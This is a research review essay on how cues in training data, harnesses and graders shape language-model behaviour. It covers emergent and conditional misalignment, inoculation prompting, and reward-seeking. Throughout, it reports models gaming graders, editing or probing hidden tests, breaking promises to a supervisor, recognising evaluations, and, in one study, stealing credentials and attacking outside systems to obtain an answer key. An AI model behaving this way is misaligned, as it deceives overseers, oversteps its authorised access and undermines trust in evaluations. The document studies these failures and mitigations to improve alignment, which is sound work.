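In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the share of such answers rose from 20% to 65% when the input resembled the coding tasks.

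Mixing good examples into the training data seemed to solve the problem. Dubiński and colleagues combined the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked questions such as how to make money quickly. In one version of the test, an added instruction told the model to write its answer as a piece of text inside Python code. The table shows the share of misaligned answers:

| Model | No added instruction, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
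|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The model had learned a discrimination, much as Terrace's pigeons learned to peck at red and not at green. The bad examples were code and the good ones were conversation, so the model could fit both by behaving badly only when the input looked like code. Testing it in ordinary conversation would reveal almost no bad behaviour.

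A prompt's topic can control a model's behaviour, as its layout can. In another experiment, all the training examples were recipes, and the ones for fish contained poison. After training on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

GPT-4.1 models trained to write insecure code for users who said it was for teaching gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the prompt also mentioned preparing a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both tests, which helps rule out the added wording itself as the cause. But GPT-4o reached only 0.3% after the same training on insecure code.

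Giving the good examples after the bad ones worked better than mixing them. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, only 0.41% of its answers in the Python format were misaligned. That was still about ten times the rate without the format, and the misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions. Dubiński and colleagues fairly describe this as a hidden failure, but the later training removed most of the problem even though it wasn't designed to teach the model anything about code.

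These models learned from data that the experimenters had deliberately made harmful. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental associations in released models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Companies assemble fine-tuning data from many separate collections, each with its own purpose and style, and a model can learn to link the style to the behaviour. One resulting error was rejecting true facts when a question presented them in a particular format. Developers are unlikely to guess which formats cause errors, so Murray and colleagues built one tool to search for the errors and another to trace them to the training data.

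### Changing the harness

An agent has to learn its harness's commands as well as the task. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compared two agents trained from the same model on the same tasks, one in a single harness called ZeroClaw and the other in three. The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each completed on the first attempt:

| Training | Tested in ZeroClaw | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
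|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training in ZeroClaw alone improved performance in OpenClaw by a third as much as training in all three harnesses did, and in Codex by less than a quarter as much. The agent trained in all three also did slightly better in ZeroClaw than the agent trained only there. The harness matters even without any dependence, since the untrained model did almost three times as well in ZeroClaw as in the other two.

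*SKT* (2026) matches the four cells more closely. It fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on records of successful work in one of two harnesses and then tested it in both. In four comparisons, training in the other harness produced between 49% and 58% of the improvement that came from training in the test harness. Some of the gap must be due to missing knowledge of how the test harness expects commands, rather than to a failure like prompt dependence. An agent needs that knowledge and would have to learn it again after any change of software.

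Comparing harnesses is harder when one gives the model more help. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) trained a small model on only one type of task, picking up an object, and tested it on several. It completed 68.5% of the test tasks with an informative harness and 47.4% with a sparse one. On a harder task involving two objects, the rates were 52.8% and 6.5%. But each version of the model kept its training harness for the test, so the results don't show whether the informative harness taught the model more or only helped during the test. Testing each version with the other harness would separate these explanations.

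Even a test in a new harness can be too easy if the harness differs only slightly from those used in training. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore separates two tests. The first uses new combinations of components that varied in training, so an agent could pass it because it has already seen every component. The second uses real-world harnesses from outside the training design.

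*Harness-S* (2026) uses other harnesses as temporary help during training. When the model fails in its usual harness, a related harness with different support may let it succeed, and training then teaches it to do the same in the usual one. This resembles giving hints only after failure. In two outside harnesses, Claude Code and OpenClaw, the trained model did better than the comparison models, including one trained on a fixed mixture of harnesses. It still scored lower there than in its usual harness, so some sensitivity to the harness remained.

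### Labels for web pages

Developers can also add a constant feature on purpose and plan its removal. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the address of the source website before each document for the first 90% of training. The model had to predict only the document, not the address. For the last 10%, which they called the cooldown, they used documents without addresses.

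The table gives average scores on ten tests for models with 1.6 billion parameters. For the right-hand column, Gao and colleagues put a suitable invented web address before each question, such as one for a quiz site.

| Training | Tested without an address | Tested with an address |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text throughout | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Addresses throughout | 50.3 | Not reported |
| Addresses and plain text mixed throughout | 56.4 | Not reported |
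| Addresses, then plain text | 56.7 | 57.2 |

Leaving the addresses in throughout training lowered the model's score by 5.4 points when it had to work without them. Three quarters of that drop came from two tests, one of common sense and one of difficult science questions. The missing cell makes the cause uncertain, because a model that had learned less would also score badly. But a short period of training on plain text more than reversed the drop, which suggests that the model already had most of the ability. Benny provided similar evidence when he quickly mastered his toy-animal descriptions once the rewards favoured unprompted answers.

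After the cooldown, the model did as well as one trained on plain text alone with 50% more data. A cooldown of 20% gave almost the same result as one of 10%, and 30% was slightly worse, so developers do not need to find the exact moment to remove the addresses. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. When they finished training one plain-text model three times, using different data each time, its average score varied by only 0.2 points, but repeating the whole training run might produce more variation.

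After the cooldown, the model's dependence on the addresses was only (57.2 − 56.7) − (55.8 − 55.7) = 0.4 points by the four-cell calculation. But an unsuitable address could still lower its score. On the common-sense test, without worked examples, the model scored 60.9% after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after the address of a message board known for offensive content.

Random strings worked as well as the addresses, provided each website always had the same string. The benefit therefore seems to come from showing which documents come from the same website, not from what the addresses mean. This may also explain why *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, using artificial languages, that labels made models worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short passage. A model that always receives the label gets less training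 in inferring those properties.

### Inoculation prompting

With the methods so far, developers want the behaviour to persist without the cue, but with inoculation prompting they want it to disappear. They fine-tune a model on data that show an unwanted trait, with an added instruction to display that trait. They then leave out the instruction when the model is in use, hoping that the trait will no longer appear.

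In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters taught GPT-4.1 to use both. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English if that instruction was absent, but still often used capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. When an instruction to speak Spanish was added only to the Spanish half, the trained model reliably spoke French.

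The method also worked against emergent misalignment. Three kinds of training data that had previously caused broad misalignment caused very little when "You are a malicious, evil assistant" preceded each example. The models still learned the narrow behaviour of writing insecure code when given coding tasks.

Tan and colleagues propose an explanation close to blocking. If an instruction already makes the model likely to answer in Spanish, Spanish answers produce little error, so training does little to change how the model behaves elsewhere. For example, if the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9, the push on the weights falls to about a tenth of what it was.

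One of their experiments followed Kamin's order of training. They first taught a smaller model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" during fine-tuning reduced how much the model learned to answer in Spanish in general, by about as much as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, so an earlier association can be enough to limit this learning but does not do so reliably.

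In 2025, Anthropic published a similar technique by Wichers and colleagues for models that learn to cheat on programming tests. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has since used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that, in reinforcement learning at Anthropic, inoculation reduced by 75% to 90% the misalignment that follows from learning to cheat. It is less dependable against the cheating itself, and Wong and colleagues (2026) found that it gave only partial protection.

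### When the trait comes back

The suppressed trait can return when the prompt includes the instruction. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated models against five kinds of bad advice. On average, 1.2% of the models' answers were misaligned without an instruction, compared with 48.1% with the instruction about being malicious and evil. Part of that increase could be simple obedience, since the instruction is to behave badly.

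Harmless instructions are better evidence of leakage. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring out misaligned answers from a model inoculated during training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues got a similar result with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code gave misaligned answers after this instruction, so it was not harmful in itself.

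Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a request asked for a certain answer format. The model then gave Hitler's name 31% of the time in that format. They also inoculated ten models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of the ten gave the name at most 1% of the time, but with it, inoculated models gave the name nearly every time. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring the persona back. A differently worded inoculation suppressed the persona in every model, and only instructions very similar to it revived the persona.

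Kwon and colleagues tried to predict which instructions would revive a trait. For each one, they recorded the model's internal state, the list of numbers it had computed just before answering, and compared it with the average state during training. They also measured how similar the wording was to the original instruction. The table shows how well each measure ranked the instructions by their effect, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship:

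| Trait and size of model (parameters) | Internal state | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

People are therefore poor judges of which instructions are similar for the model, especially when capital letters are involved. These are correlations, so they do not prove that the internal state causes the trait to return, but they could help developers choose which instructions to test.

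Reinforcement learning may make leakage less severe in practice because the model learns from its own answers and usually writes out its reasoning first. Dubiński and colleagues imitated both features with trivia questions that models had to answer wrongly. Under the original instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers, and 11.6% after training on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on answers from a model that did not reason first, 6.3% after training on a reasoning model's answers with the reasoning removed, and 3.1% after training that included reasoning. The reasoning text therefore explains only part of the improvement.

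### Conditional or gone

Leakage led to a more basic objection from Riché and Warncke (2026). They argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that any fixed line in training can tie everything the model learns to that line. If so, a trait may seem to vanish in a test only because the test lacks the line.

Riché and Warncke checked this with irrelevant lines, such as a fact about Venus. In one experiment, a model learned to speak French and be playful. Some irrelevant lines partly or completely suppressed one of these traits. An instruction to be playful suppressed the French as well as the playfulness. When they used thousands of different wordings of that instruction instead of a single fixed one, most of the French returned, but playfulness rose only slightly.

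The other experiments were less favourable to inoculation. With insecure code, rewording the instruction removed its benefit. Replacing the model's standard opening line with "You are a helpful assistant" for the test also reduced misalignment, although neither line was about good or bad behaviour. A researcher who changed that line between training and testing could easily attribute the improvement to some other treatment.

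Riché and Warncke ran each condition only once, and their results were mixed. With Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant lines made the traits spread more widely instead of suppressing them. Constant lines also don't explain everything that Tan and colleagues found. One of their instructions closely resembled an effective one but left out the coding errors, and it did not protect against misalignment.

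*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also tests models with the instruction still in place. In three models with 6.9 billion parameters, a strong inoculation instruction reduced misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and it worked better than placebo instructions. Some of the protection remained when the instruction was present at the test. If the trait had only become conditional on the instruction, it should have returned in full. Inoculation therefore probably prevents some learning, but it also leaves some of the trait dependent on a cue, and the balance varies between experiments.

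A trait that appears only with a cue may be acceptable if only the developer can supply that cue. Users of a chat model can write almost anything, so developers have tried cues that are harder to reproduce. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught a model an invented token that marked unsafe examples. Ordinary English synonyms for the token still often produced misaligned answers, though the rate varied widely between training runs.

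*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean examples with ordinary instructions to the training data. These show the model how to behave when nobody asks for the trait, which narrows the range of instructions that bring it back and helps preserve wanted traits. The same kind of discrimination training hid the effects of insecure code, but here it is used to keep the model's ordinary behaviour good.

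Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with a small set of extra weights. They train these weights to produce the unwanted trait, freeze them, attach them to the model while it learns the main task, and then delete them. This can work for traits that no instruction reliably produces, such as writing in a cipher the model has not yet learned. Across their tests, the simplest version left far fewer accidental triggers than inoculation prompting but preserved less of the wanted behaviour. Versions that preserved more left more triggers. The size of the overall improvement is uncertain because the margins of error over nine experiments were wide.

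Inoculation doesn't teach the model what to do instead of the behaviour it suppresses. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used problems about greatest common divisors to test models that tend to agree with users' false claims. Inoculation could suppress the agreement, but it rarely led the model to correct the user's mistake.

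## Cues that reveal what the grader wants

Developers can vary a task's format or harness, but reinforcement learning always requires a grader. If the grader gives slightly higher scores to answers with a neat summary, training makes summaries more common whether or not the answers are right. A model can also learn to respond to signs of what the grader will check, such as a visible test file, or to signs that it is being tested. The horse Clever Hans similarly learned to watch the person who rewarded him.

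### How a small preference spreads

Suppose that 30% of a model's answers end with a summary in bold type, and that these answers are no more accurate than the rest. The grader passes 60% of the answers with a summary and 50% of those without. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their scores, the share with a summary after one round is

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 34%.

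The share reaches 73% after ten rounds and 94% after twenty. By then the pass rate has risen from 53% to 59%, although the model is no better at the task.

The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes this kind of change for any trait:

change in the trait's average = Cov(score, trait) ÷ average score + transmission

The covariance, Cov, measures how much the score and the trait vary together. Here it is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.021, and dividing by the average score of 0.53 gives the rise of 4 percentage points. This example leaves out the transmission term, which covers changes in the trait itself from one round to the next.

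A trait can become more common without causing higher scores. If a model tends to write a summary when it has solved the problem, summaries will spread even if the grader ignores them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to a language model learning to solve maths word problems. The experimenters measured features of the model's internal state and trained only the layers after the point of measurement, so any change in the features had to come from selection. A feature's correlation with reward at the start of training helped predict whether it would become more or less common, but not by how much.

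### Length, layout and other habits

Length is a well-known example from earlier language models. Developers often trained these models with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers to predict which answer they would prefer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that rewards rose during training largely because the answers got longer. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary training. Longer answers can be more informative, but a developer who saw only the rising score could not have told whether the answers had improved in any way other than length.

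Recent models still have habits of this kind. Anthropic looked for internal signs that a model was representing a grader, then suppressed them while the model worked on coding tasks. A reader's comment on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* quotes the results from the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the technical document released with them. Suppressing the signs mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and the model's reward fell too. Anthropic did not consider these habits obviously desirable, and saw no serious increase in bad behaviour without them.

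A grader's quirks can also produce unpredictable habits. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a small model score its own answers from 0 to 9 during training. The 60 runs started from the same model but produced quite different habits. One model learned to call its answer "a full Band 10/10". This was a toy project, but it shows that a model's habits can depend heavily on which high-scoring answers happen to come up early. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes traits that pass from a judge to a model through the judge's scores, although the effect was small.

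A model can also learn about a grader's biases as a group, rather than learning a separate habit for each one. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited five biases that they had left out of that training.

### Visible tests and scoring scripts

Some shortcuts, such as adding a summary or writing a long answer, can raise the score even if the model has no information about the grader. Others depend on a cue that is present before the model answers. Programming tasks often contain such cues, because the model can sometimes find the tests that will score its code, or even change them.

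*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the model saved during a training run. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint reasoned about the grader and answered 4. In another test, a model added irrelevant code because a hidden scoring file checked for it.

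Højmark and colleagues chose these examples because they are striking, but the behaviour was common in tests designed to reveal it. Two checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of test runs and mentioned the grader in their written reasoning in 30% to 32%.

Released models can do this too. METR, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026. The model built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

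Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This could mean that the models do the work as intended, or that they have become better at recognising when someone is checking.

### When the test is the cue

A probe is of little use if the model is responding to the test itself.

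Researchers at OpenAI use the term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback that is not part of the scenario the model is given. By the end of o3's capabilities training, this reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that they could not easily tell whether the model thought it was in training or in an alignment test. A model that recognises a test may still behave badly, because it may correctly infer that someone is testing its response to dangerous instructions but wrongly conclude that the grader rewards following them.

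Cues can also make a model look better than it is. Højmark and colleagues told GPT-5.5 that a grader and a user preferred different coding styles. In one example, the model treated the conflict as a test and chose the user's style. Someone who saw only the code would have taken this as evidence that the model put users first.

Reading the model's reasoning only partly solves the problem. Anthropic found signs of a grader in Claude Opus 4.8's internal state in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the input text nor the model's reasoning mentioned a grader.

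### Teaching a model about its grader

Højmark and colleagues wanted to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader. Stating the grader's preference in the input text could make the model suspicious, so they used synthetic document fine-tuning instead. They trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the preference as a fact. None of these documents showed an AI model acting on the preference, because the model being trained could have copied that behaviour.

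Most of the preferences concerned harmless choices in Python. For example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a shorter expression called a list comprehension. Some documents said graders rewarded comprehensions, while others said users preferred loops.

The conflict matters because a model might otherwise assume that everyone wants the same thing. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions. So if the model reads documents about only one party and then changes its style, we can't tell from the change whom it is trying to please.

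In the final method, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader wanted comprehensions and users wanted loops, while the other learned the reverse. The measure was

grader gap = comprehension rate when the grader wants them − comprehension rate when users want them.

If comprehensions appeared in 90% of the first copy's answers and 20% of the second's, the gap would be 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap near zero, even if it nearly always used comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues mostly reported the gap in log-odds, where the odds are the probability of using a feature divided by the probability of not using it. This makes changes near 0% and 100% easier to compare with changes in the middle.

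To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead. They point out that the original model already favoured the grader, and that training had moved it towards users. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in one model than at showing whom a model favours overall.

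### The balance shifts during training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from a run that trained o3's capabilities without safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each, covering three coding choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law served as a comparison because it should have little influence on ordinary coding.

On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints favoured the grader over each of the three other parties more strongly. The gaps between those other parties changed much less. If the later models had simply learned more from the documents, all the gaps should have grown. The trend was clear on short Python tasks and in a test about keeping promises, but mixed on programming exercises that the model solved as an agent and on tasks with an ethical dilemma.

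The promise test shows that more than coding style was at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise after reading each set of documents:

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
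|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high in the first condition for the early checkpoint, and about 68 times as high for the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

The late checkpoint broke promises about as often before reading the documents as after, so the documents did not teach it to do this. Its behaviour changed much more when it learned that the grader wanted honesty. This makes good behaviour in tests a concern, because a model that keeps its promises only when it expects a reward for honesty may stop when that expectation changes.

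Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention editing tests, so learning to cheat seems to have made both models respond more to other information about graders.

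The evidence for a trend during ordinary training comes from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication that compared the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning, did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, so the method may not have worked on the new model. It could also be that o3's training had an effect that Olmo's did not. Either way, it is too early to assume that the o3 result holds for reinforcement learning in general.

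### Why varied training might help the grader

Learning theorists usually recommend varied examples because they make a cue that works in only one setting less useful. But variety may also favour any strategy that works everywhere, including finding out what the grader wants. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published a mathematical framework for such effects in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

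A calculation shows why. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either with a habit specific to that environment or with a general strategy of working out what the grader wants. Each specific habit starts with 1,000 times the weight of the general strategy. The 1,000 training steps are divided among the environments, and each step multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.01 if it applies in that step's environment. The general strategy gains from every step, while each specific habit gains only from steps in its own environment.

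| Number of environments | Steps in each | General strategy's final weight compared with a specific habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 7.7 |

The habit keeps its whole advantage with one environment, but the general strategy overtakes it with five. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety can likewise make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

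The result depends on how well learning carries over between environments, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Physics of RL*. If the general strategy gained only half as much from steps in other environments, its final weight with ten environments would be 0.09 instead of 7.7. The result also depends on the starting point. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which strategies that are common early in training gain the most.

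Doing the task honestly is also a general strategy, because a model that reads the instructions carefully and checks its work can succeed in every environment where the grader is accurate. A variety of environments therefore does not by itself favour either honest work or pleasing the grader. Pleasing the grader has an advantage only when graders reward shortcuts.

### Responding to a cue or pursuing reward

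These findings have two possible explanations. Training may have linked certain cues to certain actions, or the model may use whatever it has learned about the grader to work out which action will earn the most reward. In the first case, the model should become harmless when the cue disappears, though perhaps also less capable. In the second, it could find new ways to raise its score.

An agent's success in training does not show which goal it learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still ran to the right, so it had earned a great deal of reward without pursuing either the coin or the reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*,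 studied agents from more than 100 training sequences in over 250 new environments and found that salient features strongly influenced how the agents' goals carried over. This resembles overshadowing by a more noticeable cue.

Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested whether rats were acting from habit by training them to press a lever for sugar pellets, then pairing the pellets with illness. The rats pressed less when they next had the lever, even though pressing had never made them ill. A rat acting purely from habit would have kept pressing. Contrastive documents provide a similar test for a model because they change what it has learned about the grader without rewarding a new coding style. A model that writes loops from fixed habit should keep writing them despite the documents.

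However, the test rules out only that kind of habit. A model could follow information about the grader the way a child follows a pointing finger, choosing a different card when the finger moves, without any further aim. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it has learned about the grader's preferences. They have good evidence of reward-seeking in o3 by that definition, but the definition covers both a model that follows the grader as a cue and one that plans to get a higher score.

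A model's behaviour when the familiar shortcuts are not enough is better evidence of planning. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments, for programming and other tasks, that they knew could be cheated. In later simulations of cyber-security tasks, the model stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, it never made unauthorised attacks. Such long sequences of actions are hard to explain as fixed responses to a test file.

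But the same model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no way to earn more reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues also found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current task. Cues and planning may therefore work together, with signs of a grader prompting the model to search flexibly for ways to score highly.

In Anthropic's system card, making training environments look more like ordinary use changed certain coding habits significantly but reduced the internal signs of a grader only modestly at most. Those habits must therefore depend partly on something else in the environment, which is a reason to keep the simpler explanation for them.

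The two explanations make different predictions:

| Situation | Response to a learned cue | Pursuit of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar test file is present, but the model has learned that it no longer affects the score | The model still writes code to suit the file | The model stops doing so |
| There is no test file, but the model has learned that someone will score the work | The model does the task as usual | The model tries to find out what will count |
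| A new action would raise the score | The model does not take it | The model takes it if it can work out the benefit |

Developers could combine the first two rows in a version of the four-cell test that varies the file and the model's information about the score separately. The third row requires a model that can work out the benefit, because a weak model might miss it regardless of what it was pursuing.

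Even clear evidence that a model pursues a high score would not show why it wants one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take similar motivations seriously. A model might care about reward on the current task, or it might want high scores because they protect it from further changes. These motivations could produce the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour afterwards. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models mostly try to please the grader as an end in itself.

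### Changing the graders

One remedy is to use several graders, so that no single grader's quirk is always rewarded. This works best when their errors differ. Suppose every grader adds 2 points for a bold summary, plus an individual bonus or penalty with a standard deviation of 4. Averaging four independent graders reduces that standard deviation to 2, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 1, but the shared bonus remains 2. Language models trained on similar data may well share many biases.

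Another weakness of giving different tasks to different graders is that a model that can tell which grader it has can learn a separate habit for each. A wide range of recognisable graders would also reinforce the general skill of working out what the current one rewards, which is the risk that van der Weij and colleagues' prediction raises. Varying the graders should therefore work better if nothing in the task identifies them and they all reward the intended work.

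Developers can penalize cheating that a monitor detects, but this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes confining what the model learns from each attempt the monitor flags to a separate set of parameters, and deleting those parameters after training. This resembles the inoculation adapters described earlier, but the monitor's output determines during training which attempts affect the removable part.

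In Hu and colleagues' experiments, deleting these parameters could prevent even forms of cheating that the monitor had not detected, while the model still learned the intended task. Presumably, the detected and undetected forms were similar enough for the removable parameters to absorb both. The experiments used small models and simple monitors, so they do not show whether the method would work on the more inventive cheating that Qi and colleagues observed.

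Training can also reward good behaviour directly in many realistic situations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in areas including health, science and education. They tested their models on over 50 alignment benchmarks, and the models did better than one trained with the same amount of computing on more than 80% of them. This is encouraging evidence that varied training can spread wanted traits, not only reward-seeking.

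But benchmarks also have graders, so a model might have learned that graders want honesty instead of becoming more honest when nobody is grading. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training. Developers could check for this by giving the improved models contrastive documents about what the grader wants. If the models' honesty still depended heavily on those documents, the training would have changed their expectations of what the grader rewards more than their behaviour when nobody is grading.
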